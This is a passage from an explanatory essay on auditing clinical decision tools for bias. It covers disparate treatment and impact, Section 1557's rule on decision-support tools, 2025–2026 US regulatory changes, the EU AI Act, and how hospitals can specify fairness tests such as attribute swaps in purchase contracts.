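But the difference may be medically correct, as when a laboratory compares a woman's troponin with the limit for women. The federal rule on equal access by sex (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024) lets a hospital withhold a service that it reasonably judges not "clinically appropriate" for a particular patient, provided the judgement isn't based on bias or a pretext. Disparate treatment is also difficult to show because it usually concerns the decision-maker's reasons, and perhaps nobody at the hospital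 wanted or expected the model to rate women lower. That defence gets weaker if the hospital keeps using the model unchanged after the auditor reports the result.

A flip rate of zero doesn't rule out intentional discrimination. A developer who wanted to keep Black patients out of a program could leave race out of the tool and use postcodes instead. Swapping a patient's race would then change no decisions.

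### When a gap in rates is justified

Disparate impact is most developed in employment law, where a claim has up to three stages. The worker shows that a rule burdens one group. The employer can answer that the rule serves a real need of the job. The worker can still win by showing that another rule would serve the same need with less burden.

A group metric helps only with the first stage. In 1978, US employment agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of disparate impact. The chest-pain tool flags 17 percent of women and 24 percent of men, so the women's rate is 71 percent of the men's. In hiring, that would count as evidence of disparate impact. But the hospital has a good justification for the difference, because the men are twice as likely to be ill and the tool finds the same share of ill patients in both sexes.

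The care-management program would be much harder to defend at the later stages, because spending was a poor measure of need and a better label was available. An auditor who wants to help settle such a dispute should therefore measure the gap and also test other labels and inputs.

Avoiding disparate impact can lead to disparate treatment. In the blood-marker example, Tool 2 avoids Tool 1's gap in selection rates by using different thresholds for women and men. This is explicit disparate treatment unless there is a medical justification, as there can be when the same test result means different things in women and men. A hospital that set separate thresholds by race only to equalize selection rates would find them much harder to defend.

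Causal counterfactual fairness doesn't closely match either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment concerns what the hospital did with the record it had, while the causal test also covers everything that shaped the record beforehand. For disparate impact, a failed causal test could help explain why a neutral rule burdens one group, but an auditor can show the burden by comparing ordinary rates between groups.

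### The American rule on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programs. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS, added a provision on "patient care decision support tools", numbered 45 CFR 92.210. It has three parts:

- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of such tools.
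- It has an ongoing duty to make "reasonable efforts" to identify uses of tools whose inputs measure one of the six attributes.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The duties to identify tools and reduce risk took effect on 1 May 2025, 300 days after the main rule did. The provision doesn't specify a metric or an acceptable gap, and it doesn't mention error rates, calibration or counterfactual swaps.

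It applies to HHS itself, the insurance marketplaces set up under the Act, and any health program that receives money from HHS, directly or indirectly, including hospitals, clinics, physicians' practices, nursing facilities and insurers. A company that sells software to a hospital isn't covered unless it also receives federal health funding, so the hospital is responsible for a tool it didn't build and may not be able to inspect.

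The definition of a tool covers any method, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, so it includes both language models and a kidney equation printed on a card. *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, a guide from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, lists tools that assess health, recommend care or determine eligibility among those covered. The National Law Review lists billing, staffing and patient scheduling among the uses that are excluded when they are unrelated to clinical decisions. A program that gives Black patients worse appointment times might therefore fall outside the provision on tools, although Section 1557's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

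The regulation doesn't define "reasonable efforts". When HHS issued the rule, it said it might consider a hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as its developer intended, what the developer had told them about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. A large teaching hospital would therefore have to do more than a rural clinic. HHS also expected to examine the use of race more closely than the use of age, because age more often has a clinical purpose.

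None of this bans the use of race or sex. Before HHS finished the rule, the American Hospital Association urged the department not to deter "non-discriminatory and beneficial uses" of algorithms. The Connecticut General Assembly's *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* describes the final provision as not intended to hinder the use of such tools. A hospital that uses sex in its kidney equation should be able to satisfy the rule by recording that it does so, its reasons, and what it checked.

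The rule's weakness is that the duty to look for tools applies only when an input measures a protected attribute. The care-management program used age and sex but not race, so a hospital would have had a duty to identify it. But a hospital that then checked only for bias by age and sex would have missed the harm to Black patients. A similar tool that used only past costs and diagnoses could be just as biased without triggering the duty. The general ban would still apply to that tool, but it wouldn't help much if nobody checked the tool for bias.

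Language models are harder to classify because they have no separate field for race, but the note they are given may describe "a 58-year-old Black woman". A hospital is safer treating such a note as an input that measures race, sex and age. A swap test can then show whether changing those attributes changes the model's output. Section 1557's general ban also covers any combination of the attributes, which is a good reason to check results for Black women separately.

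### What Washington changed in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations, but only so far as they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which don't include the one on clinical tools, and confirms that the rest of the regulations remain in force.

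The larger change is to disparate-impact liability, which applies to neutral practices with discriminatory effects. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs, and for decades agencies' regulations under Title VI also covered such practices. In 2025 President Trump ordered the government to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That December, the Justice Department deleted its ban on methods that "have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination" (Federal Register, 2025). Another department issued a rule with the same reasoning in April 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

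HHS did the same in July 2026, with immediate effect. It argued that the old provisions gave hospitals an incentive to engage in "racial balancing" to avoid enforcement. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* points out that patients already couldn't bring such claims. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so only the government could enforce the provisions.

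HHS's Title VI rules no longer cover discriminatory effects, but how this change affects clinical tools isn't settled. The Section 1557 regulations require hospitals to obey the specific prohibitions in those rules, but they also contain a general ban on discrimination and state that the specific prohibitions don't limit it. A lawyer could argue that an unintended racial disparity still violates the general ban, and another could argue that Congress meant to ban only intentional discrimination. For sex, age and disability, Section 1557 draws on other statutes, and LeadingAge reports that HHS changed only its Title VI rules. State laws can also protect patients more than federal law does.

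So in December 2026 an auditor shouldn't report a racial gap as a violation or tell the hospital that the gap no longer matters. HHS has said it will consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. A gap that the hospital measured, failed to explain and ignored for two years would look bad in such an investigation.

The July rule also affects how a hospital can address a disparity. According to LeadingAge, HHS deleted a provision that had let programs give special consideration to race in order to reach groups they weren't serving adequately. Race-specific thresholds, which were always the weaker remedy medically, are now legally riskier. Better labels and measurements, such as cystatin C for kidney function, can reduce a disparity without sorting patients by race.

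### The model card that disappears on 28 December

Hospitals can't easily identify what a tool uses unless its developer tells them. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health-records software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these included who paid for the tool, the data it learned from, its known risks, and its performance. The list also called for measures of fairness in test data, but again didn't specify which to use. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label and argued that it can reveal a tool's potential for bias.

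ONC, the federal office that certifies the software, is abolishing the model-card requirement. Its proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, but it still drops the model cards, although most public commenters opposed dropping them. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), came out on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later, so as of early December 2026 the requirement still applies for about three more weeks.

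The office reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. It is probably right about the clinicians, but Nonalgorithmic argues that the cards' main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, and that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. That leaves the nondiscrimination rule, which requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to learn what inputs their tools use, even though the government is ending the requirement that developers tell them.

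### Europe starts with the developer

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on developers. Those who make high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The instructions for use must also describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. This requirement comes closer to a group comparison than the American rule does, but the Act sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't require an attribute swap.

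The Act also lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, when they can't detect and correct bias any other way. Privacy law restricts the use of such data, and the Act requires strict safeguards. Many European hospitals don't record ethnicity, however, so somebody still has to collect it.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to emergency triage systems from August 2026, and to AI in medical devices that need outside certification from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. As of December 2026, the duties for certified medical devices have not started under either timetable. Whether they have started for other triage systems depends on whether the postponement took effect.

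### What a hospital can put in a contract

The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance has seven elements, including risk and bias assessment, governance, monitoring and staff training. Hospitals are supposed to find out whether a tool suits their patients, which points toward comparing its performance between groups, but they can choose the test. The coalition's model card also has a place for fairness results and lets the developer pick the metric.

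The freedom to choose tests is reasonable, because a screening tool and a triage model need different ones. It also lets a developer run several tests and report the one that looks best. A hospital can prevent this by naming the tests before it sees any results. For a risk score, it could ask for sensitivity, false-positive rates and calibration by race, sex and their combinations, with the number of patients in each group. For a language model, it could also ask for attribute swaps with matched paraphrases, and for the changes in each direction.

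Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 facts into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update. Updates matter especially for swap tests, because a new version of a language model can produce different output from the same note.

The essay also advises hospitals to record how often staff overrule a tool, and uses a Medicare pilot as an example. In Texas, an AI system that reviewed requests for treatment approved 62 percent of them. Clinicians then overturned more than half of its refusals, which raised the approval rate to 84 percent. A hospital that adds race and sex to such a log can see whether staff have to correct the tool's mistakes more often for one group's patients. Equal correction rates wouldn't show that the tool is fair, though, because staff may share its bias.

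### Who has the data for each test

A hospital can compare selection rates using only each patient's group and the tool's decision. To measure error rates and calibration, it also needs outcomes, which may take months to arrive, and enough patients for the figures to be meaningful. Suppose 5 percent of a clinic's 2,000 patients belong to a small ethnic group, and a tenth of that group has the disease. The group then has ten ill patients, so one additional missed case lowers the tool's sensitivity for the group by 10 percentage points. The clinic would do better to pool its results with other hospitals or ask the developer to do so.

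An auditor can run an attribute swap without recorded race or outcomes, because the auditor writes both versions of the patient. The auditor does need permission to run the test. Software inside a live records system may not accept invented patients, and staff wouldn't want them there. The purchase agreement should therefore give the hospital a test copy that behaves like the version in use. With a test copy, even a small clinic can run a swap test on a language model before any patient depends on it. The developer can also run swaps, but without the clinic's notes it can't test how the model handles the way local staff write about their patients.
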